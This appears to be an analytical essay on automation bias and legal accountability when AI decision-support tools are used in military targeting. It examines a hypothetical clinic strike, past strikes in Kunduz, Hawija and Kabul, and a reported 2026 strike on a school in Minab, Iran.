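In the last round, however, Faas and colleagues made every action end in a crash, so participants with six options had no more power to prevent it than those with one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having a choice, whether or not any option would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them real control.

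The drone study by Faas and colleagues doesn't contradict Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people took more responsibility when paired with AI, because the two tested different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one and didn't limit what the employee could do, while Faas and colleagues gave everyone an AI system and varied how much choice it left them. But people in Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study judged themselves more leniently than others. With an AI partner, they gave "Jo", the employee in the story, a score of 64, and gave themselves 56 in the same position.

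### Influence and blame

A person can therefore have little influence on a decision and still get much of the blame for it. In the clearest example, colleagues held the cheese factory's operator fully responsible even though the calculated human share was zero. The other experiments measured only influence or only blame, so they are only indirect evidence of this mismatch.

An analyst whose screen offers one recommended target and two buttons may come to feel that the decision belongs to the software, and so check the evidence less carefully. Her superiors and the public will still see that she pressed "approve". If this mismatch is common, human approval gives an organisation someone to blame without necessarily giving it a useful check.

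### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

None of these experiments can show how many errors a real targeting cell would miss. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to actual military procedures. The West Point cadets are future officers, not intelligence analysts. Professional analysts have more training, colleagues to ask and often more than ten seconds to decide. Even the reviews of Lavender targets reportedly took 20 seconds, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong.

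The real task is also harder than the experiments in other ways. About half of the advice in the aircraft and drone-strike experiments was wrong or random, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Staff who use a system that is right nine times in ten have better reason to trust it and less practice at catching its errors. They may also have far more to review. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war.

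The experiments also leave out the chain of command. Participants had no quota and no superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel might be under standing orders to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault would lie with senior officers and not with any bias in the person who followed the orders.

The comparisons between groups are likely to transfer better than the error rates. There is no obvious reason why officers would be better than students at catching mistakes when neither can see the evidence. The findings about blame probably apply best to first impressions, since participants read a short story and moved a slider, while a board of inquiry can spend months with documents and witnesses. Still, Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Board members may start with the participants'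 assumption that the human was the one free to choose, unless someone shows them what the reviewer could see and how long she had to look at it.

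## Who can be held legally liable along the chain

An analyst who took four minutes to confirm a clinic as a target may look guilty to the public without having committed a crime. The law has several ways to hold someone liable for an unlawful strike, each with its own test. Most of these tests are hard to meet when many people contributed to the strike and none of them knew what the building was.

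### Whom Article 57 addresses

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. It places stricter duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in the passage that Queguiner quotes. They must verify the target, limit civilian losses and refrain from disproportionate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists these duties separately from a more general duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.

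The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. Most lawyers accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also requires precautions. But in roundtable proceedings from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israeli military pointed out that states disagree about the customary rule's exact scope and wording.

In the clinic case, the commander clearly decided upon the attack, and the weaponeers helped plan it. The analyst probably did too, since the plan relied on her confirmation, although her lawyer could argue that she only supplied information. The crew at least had a duty to cancel the attack if they saw patients queuing at the door. The clerk and the software's developers are harder to classify. The clerk maintained a record that hundreds of plans might use, without knowing of any particular attack, and the developers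 had never heard of the building.

So Article 57 may not cover the person whose neglect left the error uncorrected. It puts the burden on the people who used the record, which is defensible because they were the last who could check it against the building. A rule that requires human approval also means that at least one person owes the stricter duties, because whoever approves the strike has decided upon it.

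Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* applies these rules to the American missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, after an outdated database entry had labelled the building as military. It argues that the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify. It accepts that what is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. In the clinic strike, checking was plainly feasible because the attack was planned, the target was a building, and a newer photograph was already in the folder. A failure to check makes the attack unlawful, but it does not necessarily make anyone criminally liable.

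### Direct liability for a war crime

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. It criminalizes intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects and has a separate provision for hospitals. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) states that, for autonomous weapons, a causal contribution by a commander or programmer is not enough without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

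Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, says that an honest mistake excuses a soldier even if it was grossly negligent. In Heller's examples, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, and neither has one who kills a small child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade.

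*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) seems to set a stricter test than Heller's. It suggests that when an operator attacks civilians because of faulty AI-generated intelligence, the issue is whether relying on it was a *reasonable* mistake. Heller's view fits the Rome Statute better, since Article 32 excuses any mistake of fact that negates the required mental element and doesn't mention reasonableness. On that reading, everyone in the clinic case has a complete defence, because they all thought the building was a weapons store.

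The remaining possibility is *recklessness*, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for liability. The Rome Statute's general standard appears to exclude it, though some scholars argue that Article 30 leaves room for a version of it, and Heller notes that it sometimes suffices under customary law. The dispute could decide the case against a commander who knew that the reviews had lapsed and realised that some of his eighty targets might be civilian buildings. It could also decide the case against the analyst, who was negligent if she never thought about the risk but may have been reckless if she thought "a few of these are probably wrong" and pressed the button anyway. Her liability for nineteen deaths could therefore depend on what she thought, which nobody recorded, though a warning on her screen that the label was two years old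 would help a prosecutor prove that she was aware of the risk.

Dividing the work makes such awareness less likely. Suppose the clerk has heard that a charity is looking for premises nearby, the analyst knows that the label is old, and the commander knows that his staff are rushed. Together they know enough to doubt the target, but a prosecutor can't treat their combined knowledge as the knowledge of any one of them.

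American law would not make a prosecution much easier. The United States hasn't joined the Rome Statute. According to Just Security, the US war crimes statute covers murder, mutilation and intentionally causing great bodily harm to civilians, but excludes liability for collateral damage or a lawful attack.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

Heller argues that having many contributors can help a prosecutor, because only one of them needs to have the guilty state of mind. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller says a court could not convict the officer but could convict the programmer of *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly helping with a crime.

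Aiding and abetting is a difficult charge in this example because it normally requires a crime by somebody else, and by Heller's own account the officer didn't commit one. A prosecutor might instead claim that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, which the Rome Statute allows in principle, but that is a strained description of someone who merely knew about a defect and kept quiet. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who wants to finish a project on time has no such purpose. The example works best under customary law, in a court that accepts a lower mental standard.

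Heller is more persuasive about evidence. Anyone who deliberately sends a weapon against civilians, through an order or a line of code, is likely to leave a trace in the system. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably, especially in a way that broke the law of war, can hardly plead ignorance the next time. The same should apply to decision-support software. If the air force had already bombed a school because of an old label, the developers and commanders who left the software unchanged would find it harder to claim they were unaware of the danger.

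Developers have another defence that people closer to the strike lack, because months or years and many decisions by other people may separate their work from the attack. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* explains that causation then tends to depend on what the developer could foresee, and that some AI methods are so opaque that a court may be unable to apply this test. Foreseeability is simpler in the clinic case, since anyone could foresee that software which ignores the age of a label will sometimes suggest a building that has changed hands. But the developers didn't know that this had happened here, and no principal had committed a crime for them to assist.

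### Command responsibility

A superior can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates, as the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* describes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if he had effective command and control over the forces and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior must have known of such crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

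The "should have known" standard does not make the commander liable in the clinic case, even though he should have known that his analysts weren't opening their folders. This negligence standard lowers what a prosecutor must prove about the commander, but the prosecutor must still prove that his subordinates committed a crime, and careless checking is not a war crime. Heller argues similarly that if nobody who programmed or operated an autonomous weapon had the required state of mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

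If someone in the pipeline committed a crime, the commander may still be liable even though many people contributed. Heller cites the Naser Orić case, in which trial judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a prosecutor doesn't have to identify the perpetrators by name, only show that they belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. Corporate managers could be liable for an unidentified programmer's crime in the same way. Heller therefore expects a liability gap specific to autonomous weapons only if the culprit can't be identified and belongs to a group outside any chain of command.

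That may be more common in a large decision pipeline than he expects. Suppose investigators can prove that someone deliberately kept the clinic off the no-strike list but can't tell whether it was a clerk at an intelligence agency, an air force analyst or a contractor. Each has superiors, but none of those superiors controls all three suspects.

### Heller and Bo on whether the gap matters

Heller argues more broadly that none of this counts against autonomous weapons in particular. Human soldiers can also kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, such as when wind carries bombs away from a targeted military base or a pilot misidentifies a vehicle. The accountability gap that leads some critics to call for a ban is therefore an objection to machines only if they will make unpunishable mistakes more often than people do.

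Marta Bo replies that the law shouldn't treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that comparing humans with machines is misleading. Armed forces mostly combine the two. People choose the training data and the target profiles, and the machine's output then shapes what other people decide, so the resulting mistakes are hard to separate into human and machine errors. There are also no good statistics on how often human targeters make mistakes, so there is no clear benchmark for judging the machine.

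She also suspects that the word "mistake" hides failures of the whole system. She quotes a study by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, in which the targeteer can feel that the commander forced an unrealistic estimate, while the commander believes he acted on good information. According to Hathaway and Khan, each can then believe, and tell others, that the deaths were someone else's fault.

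In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller calls the lack of statistics a legitimate concern but points to laboratory studies of how stress, sleep loss and mental overload distort human judgement. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys the law of war at least as well as human soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. On decision support, he accepts that Lavender and Gospel give cause for concern, but says automation bias does harm only if the recommendations are wrong. He would keep people in the loop only when the machine can't be trusted.

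Heller is right about the clinic as the criminal law stands. Everyone would have had the same defences if an officer, rather than an AI system, had drawn up the list of suggested targets. But his test measures only accuracy, so it can miss the scale of the problem. If software halves the share of targets that are wrong but helps a force attack ten times as many targets, it is more accurate than the humans, yet there are five times as many mistakes for which nobody can be punished. His advice about when people should leave the loop is also based only on accuracy, and it overlooks that the person who approves each strike clearly owes the duties in Article 57.

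Bo's criticism of the law is stronger than her account of what should replace it. She expects prosecutors to shift their focus from people who attack civilians to people who fail to supervise, and from proving intent to proving knowledge of risk. She also worries that courts will blame the nearest operator, as in a moral crumple zone, but she doesn't say how much risk a person must have known about. Without that threshold, a court could easily convict the analyst without examining the role of whoever assigned her a hundred targets a shift. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

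### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy propose a replacement that they think judges could adopt without a new treaty. Their first idea is to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander has to train his soldiers, step in to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing the system to respect the law of war and correcting its errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring the system and being able to halt it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software, since punishing a program is pointless. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders of the parts of the system they control.

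Scharf and Bazzy's second idea is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as its accessories. They rely on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who provided weapons and support for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly made a significant contribution to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. By analogy, a commander who knowingly deploys an AI system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks would be an accessory to the war crimes that result. They prefer this to liability without fault, which they consider unsuitable for such serious crimes.

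The proposal would extend liability to the people who chose Lavender's cutoff and approved the reported 20-second reviews, as well as the officers who carried them out. It would also give developers and commanders less reason to stay ignorant of how their systems work.

But each analogy fails on an important point. Heller reports that nearly all scholars reject command responsibility for machines. The doctrine requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a "digital subordinate" can't commit one because software can't form criminal intent. Katanga knew that the fighters he helped had criminal intentions, whereas the clinic software had none. Scharf and Bazzy also extend their argument from people who *knew* that they were helping to bypass legal safeguards to people who "should have known". That is a negligence standard, which Katanga's conviction doesn't support. Judges who adopted this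 reasoning would in effect create a crime of negligently relying on software. There may be a good case for such a crime, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

### Dereliction of duty

American military law already makes some negligence a crime. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member commits *dereliction* by wilfully or negligently failing to perform a duty that they knew or should have known about. According to Just Security, this is the most realistic charge for the Minab strike, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

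If American forces had carried out the clinic strike, a court-martial could judge each careless participant separately. The clerk had a duty to carry out the yearly review and skipped it, and the analyst had a duty to check the suggestion but didn't open the folder. Neither could use the other's failure as a defence. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that either failure caused the deaths, because the offence is the neglect itself. A clerk who skipped the review of a different building would be just as guilty, even if no harm followed.

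The weakness of the charge is that it requires a specific person to have had the duty. If no rule made it anyone's job to report new clinics, nobody was derelict in not reporting them. If the supervisor's pace left four minutes per target, the analyst can argue that she did what her orders allowed. The lawyer did his job, even though the file he reviewed was inaccurate. Just Security says that in the Minab case, a legal review based on outdated data would not have exposed the error, and it treats this as a failure of the system more than of an individual. The Code also covers only people in uniform, so if the clerk is a civilian and the software comes from a company, a court-martial may have only the analyst left to try. Even if there is a conviction for failing to open a folder, the widow may consider it inadequate for nineteen deaths.

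### The state

A state can be held responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that this responsibility always applies when autonomous weapons are used, because a commander has to authorise their deployment. For future systems that could change their own rules of operation, it suggests treating the machine like an organ of the state.

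Having many contributors is much less of an obstacle to holding a state responsible, because the clerk's skipped review, the analyst's unopened folder and the commander's approval are all conduct of the same state. The state can't excuse its commander's ignorance by blaming its analyst, or say that it didn't know about a photograph in its own files.

The state may still have a defence. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, but adds that the United States considers a reasonable belief held in good faith enough to satisfy it. If the clinic had opened the night before and everyone had checked properly, this defence would probably succeed. On the actual facts it should fail, because the belief was honest but hardly reasonable. Even if the defence succeeded, the state could still be liable for failing to verify the target, which is a separate violation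 of the duty to take precautions.

The main difficulty is finding somewhere to bring the claim. The widow can't sue at the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states that have both accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. States do have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Just Security notes that American military rules require it too, but the state would be investigating itself.

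### Suing the contractor

The widow could try to sue the software company for negligence or a defective design. Her lawyer would argue that the program is unsafe because it suggests targets without checking the age of its labels. The company would reply that it built what the air force ordered, and that the deaths happened because the analyst didn't open the folder.

In the United States, she might never get to argue about that. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned when he couldn't escape from a crashed helicopter, the Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against claims about defective design. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The company's best evidence would be an air force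 document specifying how the software should rank targets, and the most damaging evidence would be an internal email about the problem of old labels that nobody had passed on to the air force.

The American government and its contractors have further protection from lawsuits over combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. Families of people killed when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims and reasoned that letting them sue the companies would defeat the purpose of the combat exclusion. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting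 liability.

### The clinic strike under each route

The table covers a case in which the air force is American, the clerk and the analyst are service members, and nobody realised the building might be a clinic.

| Route | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct war crime | One person intended to attack a civilian building or knew that it was one; on some views, conscious risk-taking is enough | Fails; possible only if new evidence shows that the commander or the analyst was aware of the risk |
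| Complicity | A crime by someone else, and a helper with the required knowledge or purpose | Fails; there was no crime to help with |
| Command responsibility | Crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about | Fails; his subordinates were careless but committed no war crime |
| Scharf and Bazzy's proposal | Reliance on an AI system despite known or foreseeable risks | Could reach the commander, the developers and whoever set the pace of work, if judges adopted it |
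| Dereliction of duty | A duty that the person knew or should have known about, and at least negligent failure to perform it | Strong against the clerk; fairly strong against the analyst; possible against the commander if checking on the reviews was his job |
| State responsibility | An attack by the state's forces that broke the law of war | Strong, because the newer photograph was available; hard to find a court |
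| Claim against the software company | A defect or carelessness that caused the deaths, and no immunity | Weak, unless the company hid a known danger |

So a state can be found at fault for killing nineteen people even when nobody in the chain can be convicted of anything worse than neglecting their duties. If the clerk and the analyst had been civilians, there might have been nobody to convict. The outcomes differ because the two bodies of law have different purposes. A court should be sure of a person's own guilt before sending them to prison, while a claim against a state can treat everything its officials did and failed to do as one piece of conduct.

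The commander's approval is much more useful as evidence against the state than against him. It proves that the state's forces chose to attack that building, which a lawyer for the victims needs to show. It also proves that the commander decided to attack what he believed was a weapons store, but that is not a crime.

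## Who was held to account after four strikes

The clinic strike is hypothetical, but American and allied forces have made most of its mistakes in real attacks, and the inquiries that followed give some idea of how often anyone is held to account for them. Nobody blamed AI for the strikes in Kunduz, Hawija and Kabul. They provide a baseline for comparison with the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, where investigators have reportedly named overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

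### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and the charity had sent American forces its coordinates again a few days earlier.

US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had meant to attack a government building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. They moved away from their planned position because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and from there the targeting system pointed to an empty field. So they searched by eye for a building that fitted the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its planned position, the system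 pointed to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The ground commander who authorised the strike could see neither building. Staff at headquarters received the coordinates about a minute before the first shot, and nobody noticed that they matched the hospital's.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The sanctions ranged from counselling to removal from command, and nobody faced a criminal charge. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that some of them had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

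### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding district. The usual estimate is at least 70 civilian deaths, and a later field study counted at least 85.

The Americans had supplied the intelligence and the collateral damage estimate, which predicted no civilian casualties. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters, known as the red card holder, could veto any Dutch mission, and he let this one go ahead. In January 2025, a commission under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on the Americans. Dutch forces had little intelligence of their own and knew too little about how the Americans had made the estimate. The Dutch could have found out that civilians, some of whom had fled fighting elsewhere,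 were living close to the factory.

The red card holder was a human in the loop, in much the same position as an officer reviewing the output of opaque software. He could refuse for any reason, but he couldn't examine the estimate closely enough to find grounds for refusing.

The Dutch public learned of their country's role in the Hawija strike only in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. Prosecutors saw no grounds for a criminal investigation, and the defence minister survived a vote of no confidence. The government paid for rebuilding projects in Hawija but did not compensate victims individually or punish anyone for the strike.

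### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at Kabul's airport.

Intelligence reports had warned of an attacker in a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and interpreted his errands as preparations for a bombing. They thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous". Central Command admitted the mistake in mid-September, a week after a *New York Times* investigation contradicted the official account.

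Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law and no negligence. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

Austin did order reforms in a 2022 action plan, which set up a centre of expertise on protecting civilians and placed specialists in the military commands.

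At least 122 people died in the three strikes, and the only known sanctions are the 16 for Kunduz, all administrative. Light punishment for mistaken strikes therefore long predates AI targeting. Three cases can't establish a rule, but the sanctions seem to have depended on whether investigators found a broken procedure. The Kunduz crew had skipped a briefing. In Kabul, Said thought that people had done their jobs in good faith and reached the wrong conclusion together, and in Hawija the faulty estimate came from another country. Someone approved each strike, but no one was punished for the approval alone.

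### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, while classes were in session, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The school had a website, and Just Security describes satellite images that show the building with its own fence by 2016, along with three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

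The number of missiles is still uncertain. Just Security's March analysis gives three, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives two. An AP reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the number among the questions still unresolved in July. The number matters because, in Just Security's account, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and telephoned their parents after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room.

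The death tolls differ too:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 pupils |
| The UN fact-finding mission on Iran | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| US senators, in July | Roughly 175, including about 120 children |

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the UN mission's figure, AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the state media's, and *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, gives the senators'. AP notes that there has been no final accounting. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's counts differ by one death, so a toll near 156 is the most likely. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils who died, though many reports call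 the school a girls' school.

The United States almost certainly fired the missile. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day, munitions experts recognised Tomahawk parts in photographs of the fragments, and no other country in the war is known to use that missile. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had done it. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had by then conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

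The Pentagon has published no findings, so most of what is known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The support for each part of the story varies:

| Contributor | Reported part in the strike | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Its database still labelled the school as part of the base | Anonymous officials, in several outlets; satellite images show that such a label was out of date |
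| An analyst, in 2019 | Left a note about the building in a system with no connection to the targeting data | Accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Central Command's targeting staff | Used the label without checking it against newer evidence | Anonymous officials, in several outlets |
| Senior officials | Ignored warnings that intelligence was years old | Three anonymous sources, who spoke to CNN |
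| Maven Smart System | Staff relied on it to flag bad data | Accounts of the unpublished inquiry; Palantir disputes them |
| Pentagon leaders | Cut the staff who work on civilian harm | The cuts are public; their effect on this strike is uncertain |
| War planners | Set a pace of more than 1,000 targets in the first day | The pace is public; its effect on this strike is uncertain |
| Approving officers | Authorised the attack | Follows from the procedure; their names and what they saw are not public |

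### The label, the note and the warnings

The central claim is that Central Command aimed at the school because the DIA's data listed it as a military building. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* attributes this to a US official and a second person briefed on the preliminary findings. A source told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the target packages appeared to have used outdated intelligence. These reports may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent. But the military label, unlike a stray missile, would explain why the missiles hit a building that had belonged to the base until about a decade earlier.

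The DIA's mistake resembles the clerk's in the clinic case, but on a larger scale. The database keepers had about ten years to correct the entry, compared with two in the clinic case. It is hard to say who should have corrected it, because several people probably held the relevant post over those ten years, and an agency with entries for thousands of buildings has to choose which ones to recheck. Investigators would need to find out whether a review was due, who was supposed to do it, and whether anyone had the staff for it.

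The 2019 note weakens the agency's position but helps most of the individuals involved. If an analyst had recorded something about the building that should have prompted a review, the government held that information seven years before the strike, which would help a claim against the state. But the analyst had done part of the job by writing the note, and the officers who built the target package may have had no way to see it, whereas the analyst in the clinic case could have opened the folder. In Minab, whoever left the two systems unconnected may deserve more blame than anyone who used them, but an inquiry can't easily pin the failure to fund that connection on one official.

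The targeting staff could also have caught the error by checking commercial satellite images, which showed the school. Just Security compares the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which also involved outdated information about a building. That bombing is a closer precedent than Kunduz or Kabul. In 2000, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others for the Belgrade targeting error. Investigators can therefore trace a bad database entry to particular people when the agency's leaders want them to.

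In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The platform that staff used to develop targets had displayed some of these warnings. If this is true, at least some people in the chain knew that part of their data was unreliable and went ahead anyway.

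The officers might still have been warned only that the record was seven years old, not that the building was a school. If the platform attached the same alert to hundreds of records, they might have come to ignore it. That would explain their behaviour without excusing it, since a known defect in hundreds of records is a reason to check more of them. The platform's logs could settle the matter if they record which alerts appeared for this building, who saw them and who dismissed them.

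No ally provided a second check. The Washington Post (2026) cites two Israeli officials who said the Americans had not cross-checked or discussed this target with the Israeli military beforehand. Israel says it had no role in the strike.

### How the account of AI's role changed

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human error was more likely. Just Security also reported that officials thought AI-assisted tools were an unlikely cause, though investigators were looking at them.

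By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review were listing flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, according to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) repeated this account under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which went further than the findings, since AI was one of four causes listed. In October, Bloomberg again reported that the unpublished report cited overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

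The two accounts are compatible. The label was wrong before anyone used Maven, so the original error was human. Staff may later have made an omission error by trusting software to catch such mistakes, and the software didn't catch this one. Just Security raised a similar possibility in March, writing that if Maven took in the DIA's labels without checking them, the software did not create the error but may have "laundered it into the strike package".

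The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's report from July. If staff were relying on the software to flag bad data and it failed to do so, that points to whoever decided that Maven could replace a manual check. If the platform displayed warnings that senior officials overrode, the software worked, and that points to whoever ordered staff to continue. Both could be true if the alerts came from one program and staff wrongly trusted another, or if the platform warned about old data in general but nobody got a specific warning about the school.

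"Overreliance" also describes the actions of people, not software. It could mean that an analyst accepted a tidy target package without looking further, or that a commander had reduced the number of analysts because he expected Maven to do their work. Much like the September 11 commission, an inquiry that finds only "overreliance" has identified a cause without saying who was responsible.

All these sources may have had reasons to slant their accounts. In March, officials might have wanted to protect a programme that the Pentagon was promoting. In September, people facing an inquiry might have wanted to shift some of the blame to a machine. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and it has an obvious commercial interest in doing so. The September account deserves more weight because it came after months of interviews and its sources reportedly took part in the review. It would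 deserve much more if the Pentagon published the report.

Even in the account least favorable to Maven, the software was one of several causes that each seem to have been necessary. The school would have been spared if its label had been current or if an analyst had looked at a recent image. The failure of one input doesn't lessen the duties of the people responsible for the others.

### The cuts and the pace

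After the Kabul strike, Austin had placed specialists in the commands to make such checks more likely. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Congress had created a special Pentagon office for this purpose, but that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office in 2025. Lawfare argued early on that the investigation should consider whether these cuts helped make the attack possible. According to Bloomberg's sources, the investigators concluded that staffing cuts contributed.

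Nobody can be certain that a full staff would have spotted the school. Specialists in civilian harm can't look at every target, and a building labeled as military on a military compound might not have attracted their attention. But keeping the no-strike list up to date is the sort of work that suffers when fewer people do it. Anyone who looked could easily have identified the school, so even a little extra checking would have had a fair chance of finding it.

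The cuts also show how decisions far from a strike can escape an inquiry. Hegseth had never heard of the school when he reduced the staff, and he could argue that he had only removed duplicated work. That is a weak excuse by Thompson's standard for executives, because someone who removes the people employed to prevent civilian deaths could hardly fail to expect more such deaths. In September, Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth. According to Crust News, it notes that the school was hit after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's requirements for protecting civilians.

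The pace of the strikes is the other explanation that involves the top of the hierarchy. American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war. A small team of analysts could check that many in days or weeks, depending on how thorough the review was. If comparing a building with a recent satellite image takes 15 minutes, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, which ten analysts could finish in a little over three working days. If a thorough review takes three hours per target, twenty analysts would need about 19 working days.

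Those times are guesses, and some targets on the first day were probably new. But the base at Minab was a fixed site that American intelligence had known about for years, and the United States chose when the war would start. Time pressure is a good excuse for an officer who has ten minutes to decide about a moving vehicle, but a poor one for an organisation attacking a building that had been a school for a decade. It may still excuse individual analysts, who did not choose the date or the length of the list. Those who did could have delayed the attack, hired more analysts or left unverified buildings for a later day.

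### The officers who approved it

If Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions was true on 28 February, an officer decided to shoot at the school. The public doesn't know the officer's name or rank, or whether they considered the school separately or approved it as part of a long list.

That officer's blame depends mostly on what they saw. If the file described a military building and gave no date for the label, their position was much like the commander's in the clinic case. The collateral damage estimate would have been little help, since it depends on the same label. If the file showed an alert about old intelligence, the officer had a reason to ask about it and would have to explain why they didn't.

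Using a Tomahawk removed one of the usual safeguards. A pilot over Minab might have noticed a playground or children in the yard. Tomahawks are launched from ships that may be hundreds of kilometres away, so the sailors saw only coordinates. In effect, the last person who could have recognised the school was someone looking at an image before the launch.

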